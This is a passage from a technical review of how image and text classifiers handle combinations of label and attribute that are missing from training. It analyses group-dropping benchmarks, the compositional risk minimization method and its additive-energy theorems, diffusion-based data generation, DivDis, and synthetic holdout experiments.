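| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,297 | 184 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4,611 | 3,498 | 1,057 |
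| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 4,739 | 1,057 | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3,738 | 56 | 184 |

The last two columns show how many images remain with the label and with the attribute of the missing combination. Without waterbirds on land, the model still has 1,057 images of waterbirds and 3,498 images with land backgrounds to learn from, but the background now predicts the label even better than before. A rule that uses only the background is right on 96% of the remaining images and wrong only on the 184 landbirds on water. If landbirds on water are removed instead, the rule is right on 99% of the images and wrong on only 56.

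Dropping either of the large groups removes most of the original correlation but creates a severe class imbalance. Without waterbirds on water, the only waterbirds left are the 56 on land, so a model that always predicts "landbird" is right on 98.5% of the training images. Without landbirds on land, the training set loses 73% of its images, and 86% of the remaining birds are waterbirds, compared with 22% in the test set. Landbirds on land also make up 39% of the test set, whereas waterbirds on land make up 11%, so a similar failure on each group would affect average accuracy very differently.

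CelebA has the same problem on a larger scale. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports 71,629 portraits of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. Dropping blond men removes less than 1% of the portraits and still leaves 22,880 blond examples to learn from. Dropping blond women leaves only 1,387 blond examples among 139,890 portraits, so the blond label becomes rare. A poor result on blond women could then come from the missing combination or from the shortage of blond examples.

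Mahajan and colleagues also report results with no group dropped, but the full training set differs in size and balance too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing group. A closer control would keep a few dozen examples of the chosen group and delete only the group's other examples. The training sets with and without the group would then be almost the same size, so any large difference in accuracy would be due to those few examples.

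If a dataset has only two labels, deleting a group leaves its attribute value with a single label. For example, after waterbirds on land are removed, every training image with a land background shows a landbird. MultiNLI has three labels, so removing entailments with negation still leaves negation words in both contradictory and neutral hypotheses.

Mahajan and colleagues also divide CelebA more finely, adding whether the person wears glasses, a hat or earrings. This gives 32 groups, and they again drop one at a time. The gap is much narrower than before. Blond men now make up eight groups, so dropping one can still leave blond men with other accessories, and the missing combination involves five properties instead of two.

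Such fine groups can also be very small in the test set. Even with no group dropped, one baseline method has an average worst-group accuracy of 26.3% over three runs, with a standard error of 26.3 points. Because accuracies can't be negative, two runs must have scored zero and the third about 79%. The score probably depends on only a few portraits.

### Gaps that already exist

Some image collections lack certain pairings because few such photographs were available. In NICO++, the label is one of 60 kinds of object and the attribute is one of six contexts: autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water. Yang and colleagues divide its published training data again. For each of the 360 pairings, they set aside 25 images for validation and 50 for testing, and train on the rest. They use pairings with fewer than 75 images only for validation and testing.

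The threshold is 25 plus 50, so a pairing at the threshold has no images left for training. A pairing with 80 photographs would count as present, with five training images. Mahajan and colleagues report that 337 pairings remain in training and 23 are missing. They also delete those 23 from the validation set, where Yang and colleagues had kept them.

The missing pairings are held-out combinations. Each context could occur with 60 classes, so 23 missing pairings cannot remove a context completely, and Mahajan and colleagues treat every class as present in training. The gaps in NICO++ may be less complete than the labels suggest, because the contexts overlap. A photograph of an animal on grass usually shows it outdoors, so if the "outdoor" pairing is missing, the training set may still contain similar images under "grass".

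The missing pairings also have small test sets. NICO++ has 17,483 test images. If the 337 pairings in training have 50 each, the other 23 have 633 in total, or about 28 each. These small test sets affect the published scores. Yang and colleagues list two methods with a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% and no variation between runs. No whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 33.3%, so the score must come from a missing pairing, possibly one with very few images.

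ImageNetBG has a different kind of gap, because only its test images are composites. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao et al., 2020), the study of image backgrounds from which it derives, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and marked where the objects were so that the backgrounds could be exchanged. Yang and colleagues train on 183,006 ordinary photographs from these classes and test on 4,050 composites, each combining an object from one photograph with the background of another from a randomly chosen class.

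The individual test backgrounds are new to the model, but the kinds of background are mostly familiar. The training set contains both fish and, in photographs of vehicles, roads, so a composite of a fish on a road is probably a held-out combination. If a dog appears on a lawn taken from a photograph of a bird, the combination may be common in training. About one composite in nine should have a background from the object's own class. Nobody labelled the backgrounds, so one can't count the composites in each category.

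ImageNetBG therefore includes both new combinations and new attribute values, though the combinations probably matter more. Unlike the training photographs, the test images also contain pasted objects with artificial edges. This conflicts with the assumption that images within a group look the same in training and test. A drop in accuracy could come from the edges as well as from the backgrounds.

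### What each design controls

Two other designs remove several groups at once. *AIM* (2025) uses Waterbirds-100%, a version of Waterbirds that omits both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land from training. Background and bird type then agree on every training image, so a model can fit the labels using either one. Dropping a single group always leaves some images where the two disagree, though possibly only 56.

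*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a "many-to-many" version of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In training, each breed appears equally often on two backgrounds, and the test set swaps these backgrounds between breeds. Every test image therefore shows a held-out combination, so combinations seen in training cannot raise the average.

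| Design | Groups missing from training | Values still seen elsewhere? | Attribute labelled? | Is the missing group plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one group | One of 4 to 16 | Yes | Yes | Depends on the group |
| Waterbirds-100% | Two of 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some pairings are odd |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | All test groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NICO++ | 23 of 360 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but some are rare |
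| ImageNetBG | Unknown | Mostly | No | Often not |

Dropping one group gives the most control, since the researcher decides exactly what is missing and can repeat the test with another group. However, some of the resulting training sets are unrealistic. A portrait collection might easily lack blond men, but one with blond men and no blond women is hard to imagine, as is a collection of bird photographs that shows landbirds only over water.

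The gaps in NICO++ are more realistic because they come from a real shortage of photographs. However, the researcher does not choose them, and they are not a random sample of the 360 pairings. The few photographs of an unusual pairing may also be odd in other ways, such as the size or position of the object. Low accuracy on them would then partly reflect these oddities.

### What the average hides

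The average over dropped groups weights all cases equally and can hide large differences between them. ERM averages 39.0% on CelebA, but its four results range from 4.0% when blond women are dropped from training to 86.7% when non-blond men are dropped. The 86.7% is well above the 52.0% that ERM achieves with no group dropped. This is probably because the full training set contains 48 non-blond men for every blond one, which teaches the network to treat men as non-blond, and dropping the non-blond men removes that correlation. Dropping a group can therefore make the benchmark easier, and the high result can offset a nearly complete failure on another group in the average.

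On CivilComments, ERM's average of 55.9% falls between two ranges of scores. ERM scores between 36% and 40% for four of the 16 choices of which group to delete, and between 58% and 65% for the other twelve. The four low scores follow the deletion of comments that mention LGBTQ people, Muslims, Black people or White people and have one of the two toxicity labels. Because the average covers 16 groups, a fall of 20 points after one deletion lowers it by only 1.25 points.

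Researchers should also report the score for the worst choice of held-out group, because people who use a model can't choose which group its training data will lack. They should name that group, since it can differ between methods. On CelebA, ERM does worst without blond women and Group DRO does worst without blond men, so comparing their lowest scores means comparing results from two different training sets. Naming the group also lets readers judge how likely that group is to be missing in practice. A real portrait collection is more likely to lack blond men than blond women, so ERM's 27.7% without blond men is more relevant than its 4.0% without blond women.

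Readers of the full results for each dropped group need to check the label codes. For MultiNLI, Mahajan and colleagues list neutral as label 0 and contradiction as label 1. The group sizes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* imply that label 0 is contradiction, because it has 11,158 examples with negation, far more than the other labels. The results of Mahajan and colleagues also fit contradiction better. Dropping label 0 with negation lowers ERM's average accuracy by four points, and dropping neutral hypotheses with negation could hardly do that, because they make up only 1% of the training data.

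## When a missing combination can be inferred from the others

Whether a model can infer what waterbirds on land look like from the other three groups depends on how bird and background combine in an image. The training data are not enough to determine this, so any prediction for the missing group relies on an assumption. Mahajan and colleagues state one such assumption precisely, prove which missing combinations it covers, and use it to build a training method called *compositional risk minimization* (CRM).

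### Energies that add up

An *energy* function gives each image a number, which is low for probable images and high for improbable ones. Mahajan and colleagues count the label as one of the attributes and assume that each attribute has its own energy function $E_i$. They also assume that these energies add. For a group $z$ with attribute values $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the probability density of an image $x$ is then

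$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)} \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i)\right)$$

For each group $z$, the *partition function* $Z(z)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. A distribution of this form is called an *additive energy distribution*.

For waterbirds on land, one energy measures how badly an image fits "waterbird" and the other measures how badly it fits "land". The exponential of a sum is a product, so an image has to fit both descriptions to be probable. The formula has no third term that depends on the pair of labels. The fit to "waterbird" may depend on anything visible in the image, but not on the background label.

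One can also state the assumption without energies. Write WB for waterbird and LB for landbird. Then

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{WB, land})}{p(x \mid \text{LB, land})} = k \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{WB, water})}{p(x \mid \text{LB, water})}$$

where $k$ is the same for every image. Each ratio measures how strongly an image points to a waterbird rather than a landbird, given the background label. The training set supplies three of the four densities, so the equation gives the fourth, and $k$ follows because a density must integrate to one.

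Earlier theory often assumed that the image itself is a sum of parts, one for each attribute. This is a much stronger assumption than an additive energy distribution, in which only the energies add and each can be almost any function of the whole image. The shape, size and colour of an object jointly determine each pixel, rarely by simple addition.

### Reaching the fourth group

The same arithmetic shows which missing groups one can reach from a given training set. A *one-hot code* represents an attribute as a list with a 1 for the value present and 0 for the others. Let the first two entries stand for waterbird and landbird and the last two for water and land. A waterbird on water is then $[1,0,1,0]$, and the missing group, waterbirds on land, is $[1,0,0,1]$. The three seen groups add up to it:

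$$(+1)\,[0,1,0,1] + (-1)\,[0,1,1,0] + (+1)\,[1,0,1,0] = [1,0,0,1]$$

In words, take landbirds on land, subtract landbirds on water and add waterbirds on water. The landbird and the water cancel.

The *discrete affine hull* of the training groups contains every group that one can reach in this way. If $\sigma(z)$ is the one-hot code of $z$, the hull is

$$\text{DAff}(\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}) = \Big\{ z : \sigma(z) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, \sigma(z^{(k)}), \ \sum_k \alpha_k = 1 \Big\}$$

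where the $z^{(k)}$ are the training groups. The weights $\alpha_k$ may be negative or fractional, but the result must be a proper code with a single 1 for each attribute.

The first theorem of Mahajan and colleagues shows that if the true and learned image distributions both have additive energies and agree on every training group, they also agree on every group whose code is in the hull. The proof combines the groups' energies using the same weights as for their codes. For example, the energy of a waterbird on land equals that of a landbird on land, minus that of a landbird on water, plus that of a waterbird on water. The learned energies may be off by a constant for each group, but normalizing by the partition function cancels these constants.

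If the training set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, as in Waterbirds-100%, every weighted sum of the two codes has the form $[a, b, a, b]$. No such sum can equal $[1,0,0,1]$, because $a$ would have to be both 1 and 0, so the missing group is outside the hull.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that the training data do not determine the answer in such cases. Adding any function $h(x)$ to the energy for "waterbird" and subtracting it from the energy for "water" leaves the density of waterbirds on water unchanged, because the two changes cancel. The density of landbirds on land is also unchanged, because it involves neither energy. But the energy of waterbirds on land changes by $h(x)$. Two additive models can therefore fit the training set perfectly and still differ on the missing group. A particular network might classify waterbirds on land correctly because of some other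 tendency in how it learns, but the additive assumption would not explain its success.

### Drawing seen pairs as links

With two attributes, a drawing can replace the equations. Each value of each attribute is a dot, and each combination in the training set is a line that joins the dots for its two values. A missing combination is in the hull exactly when a path connects its two dots.

The three bird groups form a chain from waterbird to water to landbird to land. The path from waterbird to land also gives the weights, which alternate between +1 and −1. With only the two matching groups, the drawing has two separate lines, and no path connects waterbird to land.

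In the appendix to the CRM paper, each seen group is a node in a graph, and two groups are joined if they share a value. Within each connected piece, every combination of the values that appear there can be inferred. Both graphs give the same answer. Mahajan and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Dong and Ma with a similar condition, that the graph linking the values must be connected.

Dropping any one group from Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, MultiNLI or CivilComments leaves the drawing connected. The drawing for NICO++ is also connected, despite its 23 missing pairings. Splitting its six contexts into two separate sets would require each of the 60 classes to lack at least one pairing, for a total of at least 60. Every missing pairing in NICO++ can therefore be inferred if the additive assumption holds.

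By contrast, a training set of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts gives three separate lines in the drawing, so none of the six missing pairings can be inferred. Adding red ellipses and yellow hearts would join the lines into one chain, and the other four pairings could then be inferred. In the many-to-many version of Spawrious, whether the missing combinations can be inferred depends on how the breeds share their training backgrounds. If two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share a different pair, the drawing has two separate pieces, and the combinations in a test that swaps backgrounds between them can't be inferred.

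The drawing shows only whether a missing combination can be inferred, not how accurately. A longer path needs more terms, and a model estimates each term with some error, so predictions that rely on longer paths are likely to be less accurate.

With three or more attributes, one generally has to solve for the weights. For example, suppose three attributes each take the values 0 and 1, and the training groups are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of these groups differ in two attributes, so changing a single attribute never turns one into another. Yet 111 is in the hull, with a weight of −½ on 000 and ½ on each of the other groups.

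### From energies to a classifier

Fitting the densities directly would be impractical, because each training step would require an estimate of the partition function, an integral over all possible images. CRM avoids this by training a classifier. It has three steps:

1. *Train an additive classifier on all attributes.* A network computes one energy for each attribute value, which is 4 numbers for Waterbirds and 66 for NICO++. The score of a group is $-\sum_i E_i(x, z_i) + \log p(z) - B(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the group's share of the training set and $B(z)$ is a learned number called the bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training is ordinary ERM, except that the network has to predict the whole group, here bird and background.
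2. *Extrapolate the bias.* Training fits $B(z)$ only for groups that occur in the training set. CRM calculates a new bias, $B^\star(z)$, for every group.
3. *Replace the training prior.* The *prior* is the set of group shares. CRM puts equal shares for all groups in place of the training shares, so the missing group no longer has a probability of zero. To predict the bird, it adds up the probabilities over the backgrounds.

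The second step is necessary because the bias stands in for the logarithm of the partition function. Energies of a missing group follow by addition, but partition functions do not. The new bias is

$$B^\star(z) = \log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i E_i(x, z_i)\right)}{\sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}} \exp\left(-\sum_i E_i(x, z'_i) + \log p(z') - B(z')\right)}\right]$$

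Here $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}$ is an average over the training images. The numerator reflects how well an image fits group $z$, and the denominator reflects how common such an image is in the whole training set. Dividing by the denominator corrects for the uneven spread of training images, so the average estimates the integral that defines $Z(z)$. This method, called importance sampling, can be unreliable here because the images that matter most are those that resemble the missing group, and the training set may have few of them.

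Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the method with points on a plane. Two attributes each take the value +1 or −1, giving four groups. Each group's points follow a Gaussian distribution centred on its pair of attribute values, with a variance of one in each direction. The training set omits (−1, −1) and contains the other three groups in equal proportions, while the test set contains all four in equal proportions.

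A point's energy for each cloud is half its squared distance from the cloud's centre. The point (−1, −1) has energy 4 for the cloud centred at (1, 1) and 2 for each of the other two training clouds. Weighting the two equal energies by +1 and the third by −1 gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, which is correct because (−1, −1) is the centre of the missing cloud. The same weighted sum gives the missing cloud's energy at every point on the plane.

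The best possible classifier for the three training groups splits the lower left quadrant along its diagonal and assigns one half to (1, −1) and the other to (−1, 1). It therefore gets one attribute wrong on every point there. After CRM replaces the prior, the boundaries run along the two axes and the fourth group has its own quadrant.

The second theorem generalizes this result. CRM's probabilities are exactly right for the test distribution if the additive assumption holds, all test groups are in the hull, the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the training distribution, and the test prior is correct.

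### How many groups are enough

With $m$ attributes of $d$ values each, there are $d^m$ groups. Training must include at least $m(d-1)+1$ of them for all the others to be inferred, and that many are enough if chosen carefully. For two attributes, the minimum is $2d-1$ groups, such as one full row and one full column of the table.

The third theorem covers groups drawn at random, with repeats allowed. If the number of draws $s$ satisfies

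$$s \ge 2c\,(md + d \log d)$$

then the hull contains every group with probability greater than $1 - 1/c$, provided that $d$ is large enough. For a 90% guarantee, $c$ is 10:

| Attributes | Values each | Possible groups | Fewest that can suffice | Random draws for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 19 | 861 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 91 | 2,461 |

For two attributes, the bound is too loose to be useful. After 861 draws from 100 groups, one would almost certainly have seen every group, leaving nothing to infer. Even with $c = 2$, which guarantees only slightly better than an even chance, the bound is 173 draws. By the link test, only about 50 draws are needed to connect all twenty values roughly nine times out of ten, and these draws contain only about 40 different groups.

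For ten attributes, the bound means that about one group in four million is enough. But the additive assumption then has to hold for all ten, with no term that depends on any two of them together. The theorem also assumes that combinations are missing at random. In real data they tend to be missing for a reason, and a strong correlation between two attributes removes the very pairs that would link one piece of the drawing to another.

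In a simulation with two attributes, Mahajan and colleagues varied the share of groups available for training. CRM's average accuracy was good once that share reached 20%.

### Scores with a group missing

The closest competitors to CRM in the experiments are two methods that adjust *logits*, the scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. Logit correction (LC) uses how often each label and attribute value occur together. Supervised logit adjustment (sLA) uses how often each label occurs among examples with a given attribute value. Like CRM, both need attribute labels in training, but they predict only the class label and have no separate attribute energy to recombine.

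The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first three score columns average over the choice of dropped group, and the last three show each method's lowest score across those choices.

| Dataset | LC, average | sLA, average | CRM, average | LC, lowest | sLA, lowest | CRM, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| CelebA | 57.4 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 73.3 |
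| MetaShift | 68.2 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 62.0 | 46.7 | 70.0 |
| MultiNLI | 54.3 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 | 31.0 |
| CivilComments | 65.7 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 | 33.0 | 40.3 | – | – | – |

CRM's lead is largest on CelebA, where Group DRO comes second with 67.8%. All three methods in the table score 81% to 82% there when non-blond women are missing, but CRM leads when one of the other groups is missing. Without blond men, the most realistic of the four cases, CRM scores 88.0% and the other two score about 55%. Without blond women, CRM scores 73.3% and the other two score about 21%.

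On Waterbirds, the average scores of CRM and sLA differ by less than their combined standard error. (The paper's main table lists 75.3% for sLA, but sLA's four separate results average 77.3%.) LC and sLA do worst when the training set has no waterbirds on water, where CRM scores 75.0%. CRM does worst when it has no landbirds on water, where sLA is ahead with 78.7%. The paper's text attributes LC's 69.0% to the training set without landbirds on water, but LC scored 72.0% there.

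On MultiNLI, all three methods do worst when the same group is missing from training, probably contradictions without a negation word. CRM scores highest of the three, at 31.0%, but still misclassifies more than two thirds of the examples in at least one group. On NICO++, CRM's 5-point lead over LC is unconvincing given CRM's standard error of 4.3 points, especially since the missing pairings have so few test images.

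When no group is dropped, CRM scores lower than both logit methods on Waterbirds (86.0% against 88.7% and 89.7%) and MetaShift (74.7% against 80.0% for both). Its advantage on these datasets appears only when a group is missing, which is consistent with the advantage coming from extrapolation.

The gap is larger on the version of CelebA with five attributes, where CRM scores 63.2%, LC 34.3% and sLA 33.0%. CRM gives each attribute its own energy, while the other methods treat gender, glasses, hat and earrings as one attribute with 16 values. But CRM also leads when no group is dropped, with 73.7% to LC's 52.0%, so part of the larger gap may come from CRM handling rare groups better. This comparison is very rough because the LC and sLA scores with no group dropped vary a lot between runs.

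Mahajan and colleagues also tested CRM with the bias from training in place of the extrapolated one. Worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds, from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA and from 58.7% to 30.4% on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it fell by between 9 and 16 points. Changing the prior without extrapolating the bias is therefore not enough. Since the formula for the extrapolated bias comes directly from the proof, this result is the best evidence that the theory contributes to the scores.

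### What the method takes for granted

CRM needs the attribute of every training image, but not of the test images. Mahajan and colleagues call this a key limitation and suggest inferring the attributes first, as others have done for rare groups. That could work if the training set contains some exceptions, such as the 184 landbirds on water, because an ERM model's errors on them reveal the influence of the background. If label and attribute always coincide, the training labels alone cannot show that they are two separate properties.

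A more serious worry is that attributes may interact. Suppose toxic comments mentioning Muslims are missing from CivilComments. Such comments may contain slurs that occur neither in toxic comments about other groups nor in civil comments about Muslims. Mahajan and colleagues point out that energies can take almost any form, and that one energy can detect toxicity while another detects identity. An additive model can represent such a slur by giving it low energy for both "toxic" and "Muslim", but it can't learn to do this from training data in which the slur never occurs.

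So with flexible energies, the difficulty lies in learning the classifier rather than in satisfying the assumption. The theorems require the classifier to be exactly right on every possible input, including inputs that the training groups almost never produce. This is realistic in the example with four clouds, because the clouds overlap and about 10% of the training points fall in the missing group's quadrant. It is less realistic for photographs, because those of waterbirds on water hardly ever look like those of waterbirds in a forest. For real images, the theorems explain why CRM could work, but the evidence that it does comes from the benchmark scores.

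The test prior is also an assumption. Mahajan and colleagues consider equal shares reasonable when nothing else is known. When they gave CRM the true group shares of the test set, average accuracy rose on all six datasets, as the second theorem would predict, but worst-group accuracy fell on five. On CelebA, average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 34.1%. These results suggest a different reason to choose equal shares, namely that they favour small groups, which suits a benchmark that scores the worst group. A user who cares about average accuracy would choose a different prior and, on CelebA, lose most of the benefit to the worst group.

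A missing combination can also be inferred under other assumptions about the structure it shares with the observed data. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) relates the problem to matrix completion, which estimates the empty cells of a table under an assumption such as low rank, meaning that a few underlying factors explain all the rows and columns. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives an exact criterion for when models that agree on the observed conditions must also agree on an unseen attribute.

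### Generating the missing images

One can generate images of the missing group and train on them instead of extrapolating a classifier. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, tried this on CelebA without blond women. They used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images step by step.

A diffusion model learns the *score* of an image, the direction in which a small change would make the image more probable. To generate a blond woman, one can add the score for "blond" to the score for "woman" and subtract the score for faces in general. This is correct if the two attributes are independent given the image, meaning that once the portrait is known, the gender gives no further information about the hair colour. This independence implies the additive energies that CRM assumes, so the method's assumption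 is at least as strong as CRM's.

An ordinary diffusion model violates this independence when a group is missing. All the blond people in the training set are men, so the model learns male features as part of "blond" and generates some women with beards. In a separate check, its images had the requested attributes 41% of the time, compared with 97% for a model trained on all four groups.

Gaudi and colleagues' method, CoInD, adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the squared difference between a combination's score and the score the sum above would give. With this penalty, the images matched the request 85% of the time.

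They then generated 20,000 images, spread evenly over the four groups, and trained a classifier on these alone:

| Training data | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | CRM | 93.0 | 73.3 |
| Synthetic | Ordinary diffusion | 90.0 | 55.8 |
| Synthetic | CoInD | 84.1 | 80.7 |

The fair comparison is between the two synthetic rows, where the penalty added 25 points to worst-group accuracy. The comparison with CRM is less certain because Gaudi and colleagues copied its scores from the CRM paper instead of rerunning it on their own images, which are only 64 by 64 pixels. They report a 9-point advantage over the baselines, which matches the gap to Group DRO, but the gap to CRM is 7.4 points. CoInD also has much lower average accuracy, and the test covers only one missing group in one dataset.

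CoInD has limits similar to CRM's. It needs attribute labels and training data in which every attribute value occurs and every combination has a counterpart that differs from it in only one attribute. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land differ in both attributes, so CoInD does not apply when these are the only two groups in training.

### When label and attribute always coincide

For training sets like Waterbirds-100%, one approach is to learn both a bird classifier and a background classifier, then use extra information to choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with a method called DivDis. The paper's running example is a training set in which all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand.

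DivDis requires unlabelled target images as well as labelled source images. It trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head has to predict the source labels correctly, while the heads' predictions on the target images have to be statistically independent. The method enforces this independence by minimizing the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions, which measures how much can be learned about one prediction from the other.

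Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that reversed every answer of another on the target would disagree with it completely and still use the same feature. Its mutual information with the other head would be as high as that of an identical copy. On the Waterbirds test set, where each type of bird is on land half the time, a head that classified the bird and one that classified the background would have zero mutual information. A further, optional penalty keeps each head's label proportions on the target near a chosen value to prevent any head from giving every image the same label.

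In the second stage, a person labels the target images on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. One labelled photograph of a cow on sand could be enough. Lee and colleagues report that when label and attribute were completely correlated, DivDis with 4 target labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

They also show the first stage on a simple task with points on a plane, where the source data cover two opposite quadrants and the target data cover all four. Two heads first fit the source data, then separate into functions that use different features. With 20 heads, the lines span the range of straight boundaries that fit the source data.

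DivDis's scores are not comparable with CRM's because the two methods solve different problems. DivDis has no labelled images of the missing combination, but it trains on unlabelled ones. If the target images contained no cows on sand or camels on grass, its heads would have no examples on which to disagree.

The independence requirement can also push the heads away from the features they should learn. If most cows in the target data are still on grass, a correct animal head and a correct background head will usually agree, which the penalty discourages. Real photographs also have more than two properties, so the two heads might learn lighting and background, and neither would classify animals.

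*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) groups DivDis with a later method, D-BAT, which also minimizes agreement between models on unlabelled data. The paper examines how the results of such methods depend on the choice of learning algorithm. This dependence is expected because the source labels do not favour either feature and the penalty only requires the heads to differ, so the network and its training determine which features the heads use.

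## What controlled holdouts show about compositional generalization

Deleting a group from a real dataset also changes the size and balance of the training set, and photographs have many unrecorded properties. Researchers can avoid both problems by using images generated from a short list of attributes, such as shape, colour, size and position. Every combination of values is available in equal numbers, so researchers can withhold any combination exactly and keep the rest balanced. The model usually predicts several attributes at once, each with its own output layer, so the attributes themselves serve as the labels.

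Three of these datasets illustrate the range. The details come from Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*:

| Dataset | Images | Attributes (number of values) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | A computer-generated solid in a plain room | Shape (4), size (8), orientation (15), colours of object, wall and floor (10 each) |
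| MPI3D | Photographs of an object on a robot arm | Shape (6), colour (6), size (2), height (3), background colour (3), position on two axes (40 each) |
| I-RAVEN | Simple figures from visual puzzles | Shape (5), size (6), shade (10), angle (8) |

I-RAVEN comes from a reasoning test in which the solver completes a pattern of panels. Camposampiero and colleagues treat each panel as a separate image and ignore the puzzle.

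### A grid of shapes and colours

The rule for withholding combinations largely determines how hard the test is. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) uses two attributes with $n$ values each and includes every value in exactly $k$ training combinations. This gives $nk$ combinations for training and $n(n-k)$ for testing. The table applies this rule to four shapes and four colours. Each number is the smallest $k$ at which the combination enters the training set.

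| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cube** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Ball** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Cone** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Cylinder** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

At $k=1$, each shape has its own colour, so no missing combination can be inferred. At $k=2$, the eight training combinations link all the shapes and colours in one closed loop, which puts every missing combination in the discrete affine hull. For example, a blue cube is a blue cylinder minus a red cylinder plus a red cube. If energies add, $k=2$ is therefore enough for any $n$, but ordinary training needs much more.

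### More combinations or more images?

Uselis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on five datasets, including Shapes3D, handwritten digits in different colours (Colored-MNIST) and a new set of abstract outlines (FSprites). All attributes except the two being tested varied freely. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test combinations, which favours the network and makes its failures more convincing.

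With $n=3$ and $k=2$, accuracy was close to 100% on seen combinations. On unseen ones, it fell by only 3 to 17 points for at least one attribute in each dataset, but by far more for others. Accuracy on the coloured digits fell by about 78 points, to below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. This could be because each colour occurs with only two of the three digits in training, so a network that used colour to rule out the third digit would be wrong on every held-out combination.

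Accuracy rose when the network was trained on more combinations. On Colored-MNIST with ten digits and ten colours, it was 66.0% at $k=4$ and 95.1% at $k=8$, with 60,000 training images in both cases. Accuracy also rose with the number of values, $n$, when $k$ was fixed, even though training then covered a smaller share of the possible combinations. It rose too in an experiment that set $k=n-1$, but there the share of combinations in training grew with $n$, so the two effects are hard to separate.

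Uselis and colleagues found that adding more images of the same combinations hardly helped. They increased the training set up to fourfold, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 points below accuracy on seen ones. The paper gives the setting as $n=3$, $k=1$, which would make this result unsurprising, since no number of images can separate two attributes that always coincide. However, that setting allows only three combinations of size and object colour, which provide 18,000 different images in Shapes3D, and the largest Shapes3D training set had 30,000. The actual setting may therefore have been $k=2$. More images also brought no benefit on MPI3D, for which the paper does give $k=2$.

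This matters for web-scale training because many combinations are rare or missing even in large datasets. Uselis and colleagues found that pairings such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occur rarely or never in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images.

### Features that add up

To see what changed inside the networks, Uselis and colleagues examined their representations of the images, or *features*. Features are *linearly factored* if they are a sum of one vector per attribute value:

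$$f(\text{red cube}) = u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{cube}}$$

If a model's features are a sum of one vector per attribute, "red" contributes the same vector whatever the shape, so an output layer that has learned to detect red on balls has a good chance of detecting it on cubes. The researchers measured how closely the features fit this pattern with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the features that such sums explain. They also tested whether the attributes were *decodable*, meaning that a linear classifier trained on all combinations, including the held-out ones, could read them from the features.

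With fewer than about 10% of combinations in training, the attributes were not fully decodable, and accuracy on unseen combinations was no better than guessing. With 25% to 75%, the attributes were fully decodable, but accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. Above 75%, $R^2$ exceeded 0.8 and accuracy passed 90% on most datasets. The networks in the middle range resemble the BREEDS networks, whose features held much of the necessary information although their last layer did not use it correctly.

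Uselis and colleagues also prove that if the features are linearly factored, $k=2$ is enough for a linear classifier to handle every unseen combination. Each training combination gives one equation, such as $u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{cube}} = $ the average feature vector of red cubes, so there are $2n$ equations for $2n$ unknown vectors. They call these equations independent, but adding them around the loop with alternating signs gives zero. One can therefore add any vector to all the colour vectors and subtract it from all the shape vectors without violating an equation. The conclusion still holds because this leaves the sums for the missing combinations unchanged.

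The proof also assumes that the $2n$ vectors are nearly all linearly independent and, more importantly, that the features of unseen combinations are factored too. The networks in the experiments came close to meeting this second assumption only after training on more than three quarters of the grid, when few combinations were left to infer. The result explains why factored features would be useful, but not how to obtain them from a few combinations.

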